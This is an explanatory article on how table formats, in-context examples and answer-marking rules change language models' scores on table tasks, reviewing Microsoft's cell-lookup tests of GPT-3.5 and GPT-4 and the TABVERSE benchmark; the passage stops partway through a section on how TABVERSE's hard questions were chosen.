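# How prompt format and in-context examples change language models' measured performance on structured data

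## How a table becomes a prompt and an answer becomes a score

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. A table is a grid in which each value's meaning depends on its row and column. To test a model on a table, researchers have to flatten the grid into text, write the rest of the prompt around it, decide whether to add solved examples, and choose a rule for marking the reply. Each of these choices can change the score even when the model stays the same, so scores on structured data are hard to interpret. A low score may come from a weak model or an awkward prompt, and a high score may come from an easy test.

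Here is a small invented table of patients.

| patient | age | smoker | stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 71 | yes | yes |
| Ben | 34 | no | no |
| Chloe | 58 | yes | no |

Suppose the question is "How old is the oldest patient who has not had a stroke?" The answer is 58.

### Five ways to write out one table

Researchers call the flattening step serialisation. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) on Tabular Data*, list nine text formats that people have tried, with Markdown the most common. The shortest of the five shown here is CSV, or comma-separated values:

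```
patient,age,smoker,stroke
Ana,71,yes,yes
Ben,34,no,no
Chloe,58,yes,no
```

Each column name appears once, and after that a value's position shows which column it belongs to. Ana's row has the same value for smoking and stroke, so the only way to tell them apart is to count commas. A line break ends each row. The first line is read as a header only by convention.

Markdown, the light markup common on GitHub and in chatbot replies, puts a bar between cells and a row of dashes under the header:

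```
| patient | age | smoker | stroke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 71 | yes | yes |
| Ben | 34 | no | no |
| Chloe | 58 | yes | no |
```

The dashes settle which line is the header. To match a value to its column, one still has to count.

HTML, the language of web pages, wraps every row and every cell in tags, with one kind of tag for header cells and another for data:

```
<table>
<tr><th>patient</th><th>age</th><th>smoker</th><th>stroke</th></tr>
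<tr><td>Ana</td><td>71</td><td>yes</td><td>yes</td></tr>
<tr><td>Ben</td><td>34</td><td>no</td><td>no</td></tr>
<tr><td>Chloe</td><td>58</td><td>yes</td><td>no</td></tr>
</table>
```

That is 42 tags for 16 cells. They mark where each row starts and stops and which cells are headers, but the link between "yes" and "stroke" is still a matter of counting. Key-value lines remove the counting by repeating the column name beside every value:

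```
patient: Ana; age: 71; smoker: yes; stroke: yes
patient: Ben; age: 34; smoker: no; stroke: no
patient: Chloe; age: 58; smoker: yes; stroke: no
```

Sentences do the same in ordinary language:

```
Ana is 71 years old, smokes, and has had a stroke.
Ben is 34 years old, does not smoke, and has not had a stroke.
Chloe is 58 years old, smokes, and has not had a stroke.
```

The sentences also add information that isn't in the table. The column heading "stroke" doesn't specify whether the patient had already had a stroke or had one later, during some follow-up period, so whoever wrote the sentence template had to decide. Fang and colleagues warn that when a language model writes the sentences instead of a template, it sometimes inserts new data or gets values wrong.

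The formats also differ in cost. Models read text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and queries are priced and limited in length by token count. Kim, Kang and Jung (2026), in *LTEM*, wrote 1,089 synthetic tables in six formats and asked five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions about them. The average table took 149 tokens as CSV, 217 as Markdown, 227 as LaTeX (the typesetting language of scientific papers) and 392 as HTML. Markdown used 45% fewer tokens than HTML in that study and 42% fewer in *TeleTables* (2026), a benchmark of telecommunications tables. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) reports a saving of only 8–17% on questions about whole documents with several tables, presumably because the surrounding prose takes the same number of tokens in either format.

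Formats that repeat the column names in every row add more redundant text as the table grows. *JTON* (2026) notes that in JSON, the format programs usually use to exchange data, a table with *n* rows and *k* columns contains *n* × *k* column names instead of *k*. With 1,000 rows, the key-value version of the patient table would contain 4,000 column names, while the CSV version would contain four.

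HTML's extra tokens are useful on messier tables because they can record that one cell spans several columns. Suppose the clinic adds a heading, "history", that spans both the smoker and the stroke columns. CSV and plain Markdown cannot record this, so the heading is either repeated or followed by a blank. Wu, Ritter and Xu (2025), in *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs*, describe such losses as a frequent result of flattening a two-dimensional table into one dimension.

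It is unclear how much this loss lowers accuracy. Many of the tables in Kim and colleagues' synthetic test had merged cells, yet average accuracy was 80.8% with CSV, 81.0% with Markdown and 81.2% with HTML. LaTeX scored lower, at 77.7%, but on HiTab, a set of real tables with nested headers, it trailed HTML by only 0.3 points. The synthetic test may understate the effect of format, however. A model wrote the questions and answers, and the researchers kept only those on which two small models agreed with the answer key. This sensibly removes faulty questions, but it also removes hard ones, on which format may matter most.

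### Three kinds of task

The same patient table can support quite different tests.

In structural lookup, the model has to report a cell, a row, a column or the table's size, regardless of what the contents mean. For example, the question might be "What is in the third row, second column?" The answer is 58, or 34 if the header counts as a row. If the prompt doesn't say whether it counts, a model can read the table perfectly and still get the question wrong.

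Answering a question about a table requires understanding what the question means and usually some computation. To find the oldest patient without a stroke, one has to drop Ana's row and take the larger of the two remaining ages. Wu and colleagues note that the makers of many benchmarks start with a database query or a formula and then translate it into plain English. Running the query or formula gives a single answer, so these questions are easy to score.

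In row prediction, the model gets every column of a row except one, called the label, and has to predict the missing value. For example, it might be told that Dev is 66 and smokes, and have to predict whether the stroke column is "yes" or "no". Age and smoking raise the odds of a stroke but don't settle whether Dev has had one, so even an ideal predictor would make mistakes. A low score may therefore reflect columns that carry little information about the label. This can't explain a wrong answer to a lookup question, because that answer is in the table.

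### Instructions, examples and what the examples convey

Language models come in two forms that need different prompts. A base model has learned only to continue text. Given a bare question, it may well continue with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet, so the researcher has to arrange the text so that the answer is the natural next word. An instruction-tuned model has had further training on instructions paired with good responses, and will usually attempt an answer to a plain request. In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) made an instruction-tuned model by training the base version of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on 50,000 general instructions and responses that included no tables.

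Solved examples are one way to arrange it. A prompt template is the fixed wording and layout into which each test item goes, and here is a row-prediction prompt in key-value form, with three examples and then Dev:

```
patient: Ana; age: 71; smoker: yes; stroke: yes
patient: Ben; age: 34; smoker: no; stroke: no
patient: Chloe; age: 58; smoker: yes; stroke: no
patient: Dev; age: 66; smoker: yes; stroke:
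```

This is a 3-shot prompt. A prompt with *k* in-context examples is *k*-shot, and one with none is zero-shot. None of these prompts changes the model's weights, the numbers fixed by its training. In *Do You Even Need More Data?*, Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026) run their row-prediction tests with 0, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 examples. They repeat each few-shot setting with five different draws of examples, because the result depends on which examples are drawn.

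An example can show the rule that connects the columns to the label, which labels are allowed ("yes" and "no" rather than "high risk" or "1"), and what form the answer should take (one lower-case word after the colon). Three example patients reveal little about who gets strokes, but they are enough to establish the labels and the form.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, with 16 examples per prompt. When they replaced the correct labels in the examples with randomly chosen ones, scores fell by only 0–5 points and generally stayed above the zero-shot level. When the labels were random English words from outside the task, models that had to produce the label themselves lost a further 5–16 points. The researchers concluded that the examples helped mostly by showing the allowed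 labels, the kind of input to expect and the layout, and that pairing inputs with correct labels mattered little.

Later experiments contradicted much of this. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) examined 17 datasets separately and found that the effect of correct labels varied widely, which the average had hidden. On a hate-speech dataset, GPT-J scored about 80 points higher with correct labels than with entirely wrong ones. Where wrong labels made little difference, the model usually scored near chance even with correct labels, so its score had little room to fall. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) added that Min and colleagues had measured whether answers were right but not the underlying probabilities, had used at most 16 examples, and had tested only one model with more than 20 billion parameters. In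 their own experiments, random labels made Llama 2 70B's probabilities worse on all nine tasks.

Kossen and colleagues also tested models on a task they could not have met in training, which was to tell apart private messages written by two of the paper's authors. Llama 2 models did so well above chance from examples alone, so examples can teach a rule. The same paper found that even many examples do not easily overturn a preference the model brings from training. This suggests that, for tables, examples should help most with conventions private to one company or database, where the model has no strong prior preference, though classifying private messages is quite different from working with spreadsheets.

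With instruction-tuned models there is a more deflating possibility, which is that examples mainly stop the model from answering in the wrong form. Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, measured this on nine datasets with four models of the GPT-3.5 generation. They sorted every reply into one of three bins: outside the set of allowed labels, inside the set but in wording the marking script could not recognise, or recognisable. Then they tracked how replies moved when the prompt gained five examples. If *N* is the number of test items, the gain from what they call discrimination is

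(wrong answers that became right − right answers that became wrong) / *N*,

counting only replies that were recognisable both before and after. The gains from label set and wording use the same kind of subtraction, for correct replies that moved into the recognisable bin and out of it. Most of the improvement came from replies becoming recognisable. Discrimination was small and erratic, and on every dataset it was negative for at least one model. Simply listing the allowed labels in the instruction did about as well as the five examples. Discrimination did rise when the researchers picked examples that resembled the test item.

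The labels shown in the examples can also reduce accuracy. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six base models of up to 8 billion parameters eight examples that all carried one label, and tested them on items whose correct answer was the other label. Accuracy was 12% or less, compared with 51–86% with balanced examples. When the labels were nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", the models assigned 42–67% of the probability to those words and under 0.2% to the right answer. These models seem to treat the labels in the examples as the full list of permitted answers. The effect was weaker in one instruction-tuned model that received the prompt in its normal chat format.

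Liu's tasks were simple word classifications, but the problem is also likely in tables where one class is rare. If 5% of patients have had a stroke, eight patients drawn at random will all be labelled "no" about two times in three (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). Grushina and colleagues avoid this by drawing examples from each class. An experimenter who doesn't may find that examples lower performance and attribute the drop to the model rather than to how the examples were chosen.

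### Turning a reply into a number

Exact match is the simplest scoring rule. A reply counts as correct only if its text is identical to the reference answer after light clean-up, such as lowercasing and removing stray punctuation. For the question about the oldest patient without a stroke, "58" passes, but "58 years" and "Chloe, who is 58" fail even though both give the correct age.

Relaxed rules give credit for such replies. One of them, token F1, measures the overlap in words. It takes the share of the reply's words that are in the reference (precision) and the share of the reference's words that are in the reply (recall), and computes

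F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The reply "58 years" has precision 1/2 and recall 1, so its F1 is 0.67. The longer reply has precision 1/4 and gets 0.40. A numeric match extracts the number and accepts it if it lies within a set tolerance, so both replies get full marks. For the same HTML prompts, Kim and colleagues report scores of 0.812 by exact match, 0.844 by token F1 and 0.945 by numeric match, though numeric match can apply only to answers that contain numbers. A loose enough rule will also pass a reply that lists every age in the table. Researchers disagree about how much of the reported sensitivity to format is an effect of strict marking.

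Replies that no rule can interpret count as wrong. In Kim and colleagues' test, this may explain most of why accuracy was 3.5 points lower with LaTeX tables than with HTML, since 2.7% of replies were invalid with LaTeX and only 0.1% with HTML.

A researcher can also choose the answer from the model's probabilities instead of reading a reply. A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, so the researcher can end the prompt at "stroke:" and take whichever of "yes" and "no" is more probable. Min and colleagues chose labels by this sort of comparison. The answer is then always an allowed label, so examples can no longer help by getting the model to answer in the right format.

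A model's accuracy is usually compared with the majority-class baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common label. Lift is the model's accuracy minus that baseline, in percentage points. Gorla and Puduppully computed it for Tabula-8B, a version of Llama 3 8B trained on millions of tables. On a stroke-prediction dataset, the model and the baseline both scored 94.9%, so the lift was zero. Among 1,000 such patients, always answering "no" would be right for the 949 who had no stroke and wrong for all 51 who did. On a dataset of Uber trips, Tabula-8B scored 84.5% against a baseline of 93.2%, a lift of −8.7 points.

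A model can have zero lift and still have learned something. Another model that found 20 of the 51 stroke patients and raised 20 false alarms among the rest would also get 949 right. Gorla and Puduppully therefore report Cohen's kappa as well, which measures agreement beyond what the label frequencies would produce by chance. That model's kappa would be about 0.41. Tabula-8B's kappa on the stroke data was 0.000, so its zero lift does mean that it had learned nothing.

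ROC-AUC measures how well the model ranks cases, regardless of the cut-off between "yes" and "no". It is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose a model gives two stroke patients probabilities of 0.30 and 0.12, and gives three other patients 0.15, 0.05 and 0.02. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model answers "no" for all five, gets three right and has zero lift. But the stroke patient has the higher probability in five of the six possible pairs of a stroke patient and another patient. The ROC-AUC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A hospital could use this model to decide whom to examine first.

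Grushina and colleagues use ROC-AUC to compare generated answers with label probabilities, and the gap between the two depends on the model. Without examples, Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, scored 0.714 from generated answers and 0.701 from probabilities. The 1.7-billion-parameter version scored 0.623 from generated answers and 0.532 from probabilities, so testing it only by probabilities would have suggested that it was close to guessing.

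The model's performance may be even closer to chance, because the paper replaces any ROC-AUC below 0.5 with one minus that value. It argues that one could always reverse the classifier's answers, but knowing when to reverse them requires the true labels. A model that guesses will score slightly above 0.5 on some datasets and slightly below on others, and this correction puts all of those scores above 0.5. An average of 0.53 is therefore weaker evidence of skill than it looks.

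### The elicitation gap

Elicitation means using prompts, examples, tools or light training to bring out an ability a model already has. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warns that evaluators who skip it may significantly underestimate a model's abilities. It cites research in which the gains from elicitation were comparable to those from 5–20 times more training compute. That range covers elicitation techniques in general, not prompt wording alone.

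For prompts alone, one can define the gap precisely. Let *S*(*p*) be the model's score with prompt *p*, with the weights, the test items and the marking rule all fixed. Then

elicitation gap = *S*(best prompt found) − *S*(prompt used).

Nobody can try every prompt, so the best one found depends on which prompts were tried and how long the search ran. Kim and colleagues' figures can be treated as a very small search over six table formats, with the rest of the template fixed. The highest average, 81.3%, came from their own extension of Markdown. The gap between the starting format and the best one found would be 3.6 points for someone who started with LaTeX and 0.5 for someone who started with CSV. A wider search that kept these six formats and also varied the instructions and examples could only match or raise the 81.3%, because adding candidates never lowers a maximum. However, some of any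 increase would be luck if the same test items were used both to choose the best prompt and to score it.

An elicitation gap means little unless readers know the search method and its budget, such as the number of prompts tried. If the gap is zero after six formats, none of the six beat the prompt in use, but the model might still do better with a prompt that wasn't tried.

METR (2024), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, includes a similar caution in its guidelines. It tells evaluators to use the highest-performing version of a model and its surrounding software, then sort the remaining failures into "spurious" ones, which are easy to fix and don't reflect a real limit on capability, and ones with no obvious fix. If a model answers "58 years" and fails on exact match, the failure is spurious, and one more line in the prompt will probably fix it. If the model answers 71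 because it overlooked Ana's stroke, and keeps doing so in every format and with every set of examples the evaluator tries, a real limit is the better explanation.

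## Microsoft's cell-lookup tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In *Table Meets LLM*, Sui, Zhou and colleagues (2023), a team mostly from Microsoft, found that leading models often got structural lookup wrong, even though it ought to be easy. They built a benchmark for "structural understanding capabilities" (SUC) and used it to compare ways of writing the prompt. They ran most of the tests on text-davinci-003, an OpenAI GPT-3.5 model with room for about 4,000 tokens, and a smaller set on GPT-4. Both models are obsolete and their scores are only of historical interest, but later benchmarks still borrow the tasks.

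### Seven questions about structure

The tables came from five public datasets built on Wikipedia. The team set aside the datasets' own questions and wrote new ones from seven templates. Applied to the patient table, they would look roughly like this:

| Task | Question |
|---|---|
| Table partition | What are the first and last cells of the table? |
| Size detection | How many rows and how many columns are there? |
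| Merged-cell detection | What is the column index of a cell that spans more than one column? |
| Cell lookup | At which row and column index is "58"? |
| Reverse lookup | What is the value at row index 2, column index 1? |
| Column retrieval | What is the name of the column with index 1? |
| Row retrieval | What are the values in row 2? |

The task names can be misleading because cell lookup means finding the position of a given value, while reverse lookup means finding the value at a given position. The paper describes column retrieval as listing every value in a column, but under the prompt it uses, the model only has to give the column's name.

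Before testing, Sui and colleagues removed any question that text-davinci-003 answered correctly every time in repeated trials. This makes the benchmark harder than ordinary tables would be, and it probably exaggerates GPT-4's advantage, because the filter removed questions that GPT-3.5 reliably answered correctly without doing the same for GPT-4. Kim and colleagues' filter raised scores instead.

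The sample sizes are a little uncertain. The team reports drawing 1,500 tables per task for GPT-3.5 and 300 for GPT-4. But nearly every GPT-3.5 accuracy ends in .00, .33 or .67, as it would with 300 questions. Some GPT-4 scores, such as 83.43%, are impossible with 300 questions marked right or wrong. With 300 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so small differences on a single task could be due to chance.

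### HTML came first, by a margin that depended on the model

The experiment compared five serialisations. The baseline put a separator such as a vertical bar between cells. The others were Markdown, JSON, HTML and XML, which is similar to HTML but lets the writer choose the tag names. Every prompt in this comparison included one worked example. The averages below weight the seven tasks equally.

| Format | GPT-3.5, all tasks | GPT-4, all tasks | GPT-3.5, cell lookup | GPT-4, cell lookup |
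|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separators | 55.7% | 70.2% | 39.7% | 72.5% |
| Markdown | 54.7% | 71.8% | 43.3% | 71.9% |
| JSON | 55.8% | 70.2% | 42.7% | 68.3% |
| XML | 56.5% | 72.8% | 43.3% | 72.3% |
| HTML | 62.4% | 73.6% | 44.0% | 73.3% |

In the paper's best-known result, GPT-3.5 scored 6.76 points lower with separator-delimited text than with HTML. GPT-4's gap was about half as large, at 3.4 points.

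The other widely repeated figure, a best overall accuracy of 65.43%, also belongs to GPT-3.5. It comes from an HTML prompt without partition marks, one of the optional parts described below. GPT-4 averaged 73.6% with the ordinary HTML prompt. Microsoft's *Improving LLM understanding of structured data and exploring advanced prompting methods*, a summary for a general audience, introduces the tests as evaluations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then calls 65.43% the highest overall accuracy without naming a model. The paper's history may explain part of the confusion. Its first version, posted in May 2023 as *Evaluating and Enhancing Structural Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models on Tables*, mentions only the GPT-3 family in its abstract. Later versions added GPT-4 to a text that was otherwise about the older model.

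HTML's lead over separators for GPT-3.5 is too large to be sampling luck, but more than half of it comes from one task. On size detection, the model scored 67% with HTML and 42% with separators. Without that task, the average gap falls from 6.8 points to 3.7. On reverse lookup, HTML scored lowest of the five formats.

Sui and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 was more familiar with HTML and XML because it had seen a great deal of web data in training. This is plausible for HTML. But XML beat plain separators by less than a point, so tags alone did not help much, and the explanation would have to depend on familiarity with HTML's tags in particular.

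HTML's advantage also shrank on tasks closer to real use. The team ran GPT-3.5 on the datasets' original tasks: checking claims (TabFact and FEVEROUS), answering questions (SQA, and HybridQA, which adds text passages to the table) and writing a sentence about highlighted cells (ToTTo). HTML beat separators by an average of 1.1 points across the four datasets scored by accuracy. On ToTTo, separators scored slightly higher on the main measure. Switching to HTML for question answering is therefore likely to add far less than 6.76 points.

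### Removing one part of the prompt at a time

Besides the table and the question, the full prompt assigned the model a role, explained the format (for HTML, a few lines on what each tag means), and included one solved example. It put the question before the table and used partition marks, special symbols that set off parts of the input. Sui and colleagues ran ablations with GPT-3.5 for all five formats, removing one part of the prompt and keeping the rest so that any change in the score reflected that part.

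With HTML, removing the partition marks raised the average from 62.4% to 65.4%, and removing the format explanation raised it to 64.6%. Removing the role lowered it to 60.5%. Moving the question from before the table to after it lowered the score by about 6 points with HTML and by an average of 6.81 points across the five formats.

Partition marks and the format explanation were meant to clarify the table, but they made GPT-3.5 worse at cell lookup. With HTML, its accuracy rose from 44% to 59% without partition marks and to 52% without the format explanation. Removing either one raised accuracy in every other format too. Sui and colleagues suspect that the extra structural information biased the model's search. The 44% in the main comparison therefore understates GPT-3.5's ability on this task by at least 15 points. The ablation did not include GPT-4, so it doesn't show how much of GPT-4's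 29-point lead on cell lookup would remain if both models had their best prompts.

Removing the worked example lowered accuracy far more than any other change. Average accuracy with HTML fell by 30.38 points, from 62.4% to 32.0%. The next table compares each task's loss with its format spread, the difference between the best and worst of the five formats when the prompt included the example. All the figures are for GPT-3.5.

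| Task | HTML, one example | HTML, no example | Loss (points) | Format spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table partition | 96.7% | 63.0% | 33.7 | 4.3 |
| Size detection | 67.0% | 16.7% | 50.3 | 26.3 |
| Merged-cell detection | 76.7% | 38.0% | 38.7 | 6.7 |
| Cell lookup | 44.0% | 9.3% | 34.7 | 4.3 |
| Reverse lookup | 47.3% | 17.3% | 30.0 | 7.7 |
| Column retrieval | 63.3% | 50.0% | 13.3 | 28.0 |
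| Row retrieval | 42.0% | 30.0% | 12.0 | 13.3 |
| All seven | 62.4% | 32.0% | 30.4 | 7.7 |

On average, the example mattered about four times as much as the choice of format. It also mattered more than the choice of model, since switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with the same HTML prompt added 11 points. For column and row retrieval, however, format mattered at least as much as the example.

GPT-3.5 did best with HTML only when the prompt included an example. Without one, it averaged 33.2% with separators, 32.8% with JSON, 32.0% with HTML, and about 27% with Markdown or XML.

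Sui and colleagues conclude that learning structural information depends heavily on in-context learning, which is a large claim to rest on one example. The example more likely showed GPT-3.5 which of several possible answers would be marked correct. The model had already read and written tables in many formats, so it could hardly have learned what a table is from a single solved question. Badly formatted replies seem to explain less of the effect, since the team found that over 90% of answers followed the requested form, and they used pattern-matching rules to interpret the rest. But that is an overall figure, and the share could well have been lower without an example to copy.

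### Asking the model to make notes first

The same paper also tries to improve scores by spending a second request on each question. The method, self-augmented prompting, works as follows:

1. The prompt contains the table, but a request for notes replaces the real task. In the most successful version, the request is to identify the "critical values and ranges" relevant to the statement or question.
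2. The model writes a short passage in reply.
3. A second prompt contains the original task with that passage added, and the same model gives its final answer.

Microsoft illustrates this with a table of the racing driver Antoine Salamin's results. The model's first reply summarises the years, races, podiums and range of points. With this summary in the prompt, the model's second reply is a sentence about the 1989 season, including the number of races and the final position.

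Compared with an ordinary one-shot prompt, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 72.0% to 74.4% on TabFact, from 46.1% to 48.2% on HybridQA and from 73.8% to 76.5% on SQA. The gain on FEVEROUS was smaller, at 0.76 points in the results table and 0.84 in the abstract. On ToTTo, the BLEU-4 score rose from 17.2 to 22.9. BLEU-4 measures how many short runs of words, up to four long, a generated sentence shares with a reference sentence.

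Accuracy depended on what the notes contained. When the model instead wrote its own explanation of the table format, accuracy rose by no more than 0.6 points on any of the four datasets. A description of the table's structure helped more, and on FEVEROUS it produced the largest gain of any type of note, 1.7 points. These notes could be wrong. In the sample that Sui and colleagues print, the model writes that a table of marshals has four columns and then describes a fifth.

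Self-augmented prompting raised GPT-3.5's scores by a few points, but it is unclear why. The comparison has no control in which the model reasons step by step before answering, so the gains could come from writing anything relevant first, rather than from noting values and ranges. The method also requires a second call to the model. GPT-4 with a plain HTML prompt beat GPT-3.5 with self-augmented prompting on TabFact, HybridQA and FEVEROUS, but lost on SQA and ToTTo. The results don't show how much further better prompting could raise GPT-3.5's scores.

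### Other tasks and scrambled tables gave another ranking

A second group at Microsoft soon found that HTML did not rank first again in a different set of lookup tests. In *Tabular Representation, Noisy Operators, and Impacts on Table Structure Understanding Tasks*, Singha, Cambronero and colleagues (2023) tested the same text-davinci-003 model on tables from Kaggle, a site where data scientists share datasets. They wrote each table in eight formats. One, DFLoader, is a snippet of Python code that builds the table in pandas, a data-analysis library. Another, DataMatrix, writes each row as a list of values.

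Averaged over four fact-finding tasks, DFLoader led with 79.8%, followed by JSON with 77.9%. CSV scored 75.8%, HTML 71.4% and Markdown 67.3%. DFLoader came first overall without winning any single task:

- JSON was best at finding the value at given coordinates, with 71.4%, and marginally best at identifying a column's data type.
- HTML was best at naming the column that contains a given value, with 79.8%.
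- DataMatrix was best at finding the row that contains a given value, with 87.4%. HTML was worst, with 52.3%.

HTML did poorly even though its tables were often smaller, which should have made the search easier. Its tags used so much of the 4,097-token limit that some prompts could fit only half as many rows.

Singha and colleagues also asked the model to rearrange whole tables, for example by reordering the columns. The DFLoader format averaged 98.6% and Markdown 36.1% on cell-level F1, which credits each value in its correct place. DataMatrix scored above 90% on two of these tasks but zero on transposing a table (swapping its rows and columns).

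The team altered the tables in eight ways before asking the questions. They shuffled the rows or columns, transposed the table, merged neighbouring columns, or joined each row into a single string. They also replaced the column names with random characters or a numbered sequence (col_0, col_1 and so on), or shuffled the names while leaving the data in place.

The same change to a table could help in one format and hurt in another. Using numbered column names raised accuracy at naming the column that holds a value from 65% to 90% in JSON, but lowered it from 80% to 44% in HTML. Shuffling the rows cut row-finding accuracy from 83% to 38% in DFLoader, but by only 7 points in JSON. JSON probably held up better because it keeps each row's label next to its contents, whereas DFLoader writes out one column at a time, so the model has to match positions across separate lists.

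Transposing a JSON table produced the oddest result. Accuracy at finding a value from its coordinates rose from 71% to 92%, but accuracy at naming the column that contains a value fell from 65% to zero, and accuracy at naming the row fell from 79% to under 3%. Singha and colleagues read the replies and found that the model often ignored the transposition and gave the old headers, now row labels, as column names. In those cases it had found the right cell but misidentified the axis, which the column-lookup score doesn't distinguish from finding the wrong cell.

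### Finding the cell and knowing how to count

The SUC questions have a similar ambiguity. In the patient table, Chloe's age, 58, is at row 2, column 1 when counting from zero without the header, and at row 3, column 2 when counting from one. If the header counts as a row, the answer becomes row 3, column 1 or row 4, column 2. All four answers describe the same cell, but an exact marking rule accepts only one. Size detection is also ambiguous, since the table has three rows without the header and four with it.

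Sui and colleagues print seven prompts, and only the one for merged cells specifies that the index starts at 0. In the others, the worked example was the main indication of where to start counting. If the answer key used indexes starting at 0, a model that counted from 1 would get almost every zero-shot cell-lookup question wrong. GPT-3.5's drop from 44% to 9% without the example could therefore reflect trouble finding cells, counting from the wrong number, or both.

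The ablation offers some evidence that confusion about where the index starts was not the only problem. Merged-cell detection lost 39 points without the example, even though its prompt states where the index starts. Row and column retrieval lost only 12 and 13 points, although they also depend on an index and their prompts don't state where it starts. The example must have conveyed other things too, perhaps including what counted as a merged cell. Results from Singha and colleagues suggest that indexing still mattered. Their tables had explicit row labels, which remove much of the doubt about rows, and the same model generally did better at finding rows. But their tables and questions differed in too many other ways to show that the labels caused the improvement.

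Stating the convention in the prompt without an example, or checking each wrong answer against the other conventions, would have helped. *TABVERSE* (Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) later ran adapted versions of the templates zero-shot on newer models, and the same question about conventions arises there. GPT-3.5's 9% is best treated as a lower bound. With an example in the prompt and no partition marks, the same model located the cell in the expected notation 59% of the time.

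## The same tables as HTML, Markdown, LaTeX and images: TABVERSE

Most of the 2023 Microsoft prompts didn't specify where to start counting rows, so GPT-3.5 could find the right cell and still give the wrong number. Ahsan and colleagues tested this problem with TABVERSE, a benchmark that asks newer models the same questions about the same tables, presented in several forms. The choice of text format barely affected the strongest models on ordinary questions, but it could matter a lot when questions referred to rows by number. GPT-5.2 copied out the requested row 84.4% of the time from HTML and 3.5% of the time from LaTeX. Much of that drop probably came from whether the model counted the header as a row.

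### Six versions of each table

The questions come from five public datasets, four of which Sui and colleagues had also used. Ahsan and colleagues kept the 6,097 questions that can be answered from a single table and chose 700 of them, covering 629 tables. There are 100 questions in each of seven categories, including simple lookups, lists of several values, arithmetic and comparisons. In two of the categories, the model must judge whether a statement is true, so a model that guessed on those 200 questions and got every other question wrong would score about 14%.

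Each table appears as HTML, Markdown and LaTeX. In plain LaTeX, the patient table looks like this:

```
\begin{tabular}{llll}
patient & age & smoker & stroke \\
Ana & 71 & yes & yes \\
Ben & 34 & no & no \\
Chloe & 58 & yes & no \\
\end{tabular}
```

Unlike the HTML and Markdown versions, this code doesn't mark the first line as a header.

The researchers also made an image from each text version, with standard fonts, padding and widths. They rendered the HTML in a browser, converted the Markdown to HTML before rendering it, and compiled the LaTeX into a PDF. The three images of a table therefore look much more alike than the three text versions do.

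TABVERSE tested 17 models, of which four accept only text and 13 are vision-language models, which also accept images. All tests were zero-shot and used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. The main score was exact match.

### Format made little difference to the best models' answers

The next table gives question-answering accuracy when the models received tables as text. Under the relaxed rule, a longer reply counts as correct if it contains the reference answer as a complete phrase or number.

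| Model | HTML, exact | LaTeX, exact | Markdown, exact | HTML, relaxed | LaTeX, relaxed | Markdown, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.4% | 72.3% | 71.9% | 72.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4% | 57.3% | 58.0% | 66.0% | 65.3% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.4% | 52.1% | 53.3% | 59.1% | 57.4% | 59.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 51.1% | 48.4% | 46.6% | 61.4% | 60.9% | 62.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 45.3% | 43.6% | 39.7% | 62.9% | 60.9% | 63.0% |
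| TAMA-Qwen3 | 18.3% | 19.1% | 20.7% | 52.0% | 53.7% | 52.7% |

GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash each have a format spread of 0.7 points under exact match, or five questions out of 700. A score near 50% on 700 questions has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so neither spread shows a real effect of format.

Qwen3-30B, a text-only open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, appears more sensitive to format. Under exact match, it answered 32 more questions correctly with HTML than with Markdown. But under the relaxed rule, Markdown leads by about a point. The model apparently found the answers just as often in Markdown tables but more often added extra words around them. An engineer who saw only the exact-match scores might convert every table to HTML, even though a firmer instruction to give only the answer could be enough.

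The relaxed rule also changes which models look strong. Qwen3-VL-30B scores lower than the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B in all three formats under exact match, but higher in all three under relaxed matching. TAMA-Qwen3, which its developers trained specifically on tables, rises from below 21% under exact match to above 50% under relaxed matching. It is clearly bad at giving a bare answer, so its exact-match score alone doesn't show that it reads tables poorly.

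The relaxed scores are best treated as upper estimates, because a reply to a true-or-false question can be marked correct if it happens to contain the right digit.

Other recent comparisons also find small average differences, with exceptions for particular models. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents answer questions from a large collection of documents, compared HTML with Markdown that preserves nested headers. HTML gave more correct answers for seven of 11 agents. If each format were equally likely to win, HTML would win for at least seven agents about 27% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence for HTML. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 did substantially better with Markdown. In *TeleTables*, HTML was best for most models, but Llama models did marginally better with Markdown.

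An average difference can also come mostly from one model. Across the five models that Kim and colleagues tested, scores averaged 3.6 points lower with LaTeX than with their extended Markdown, but Qwen3-235B alone accounted for about 84% of that gap. It lost roughly 15 points with LaTeX, while GPT-5 lost less than one and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no significant difference. The average would therefore be a poor forecast for any of the five.

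### Half the questions are hard by design

Ahsan and colleagues deliberately made half of TABVERSE's 700 questions hard, and they used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash to decide which ones qualified. GPT-5.2's error rate of more than 40% on TABVERSE therefore can't be assumed to hold for ordinary table questions.

The two models answered every question from each of the three images of its table, making six attempts per question. The researchers labelled a question hard if at most three attempts were right and easy otherwise, then selected 350 hard and 350 easy questions.

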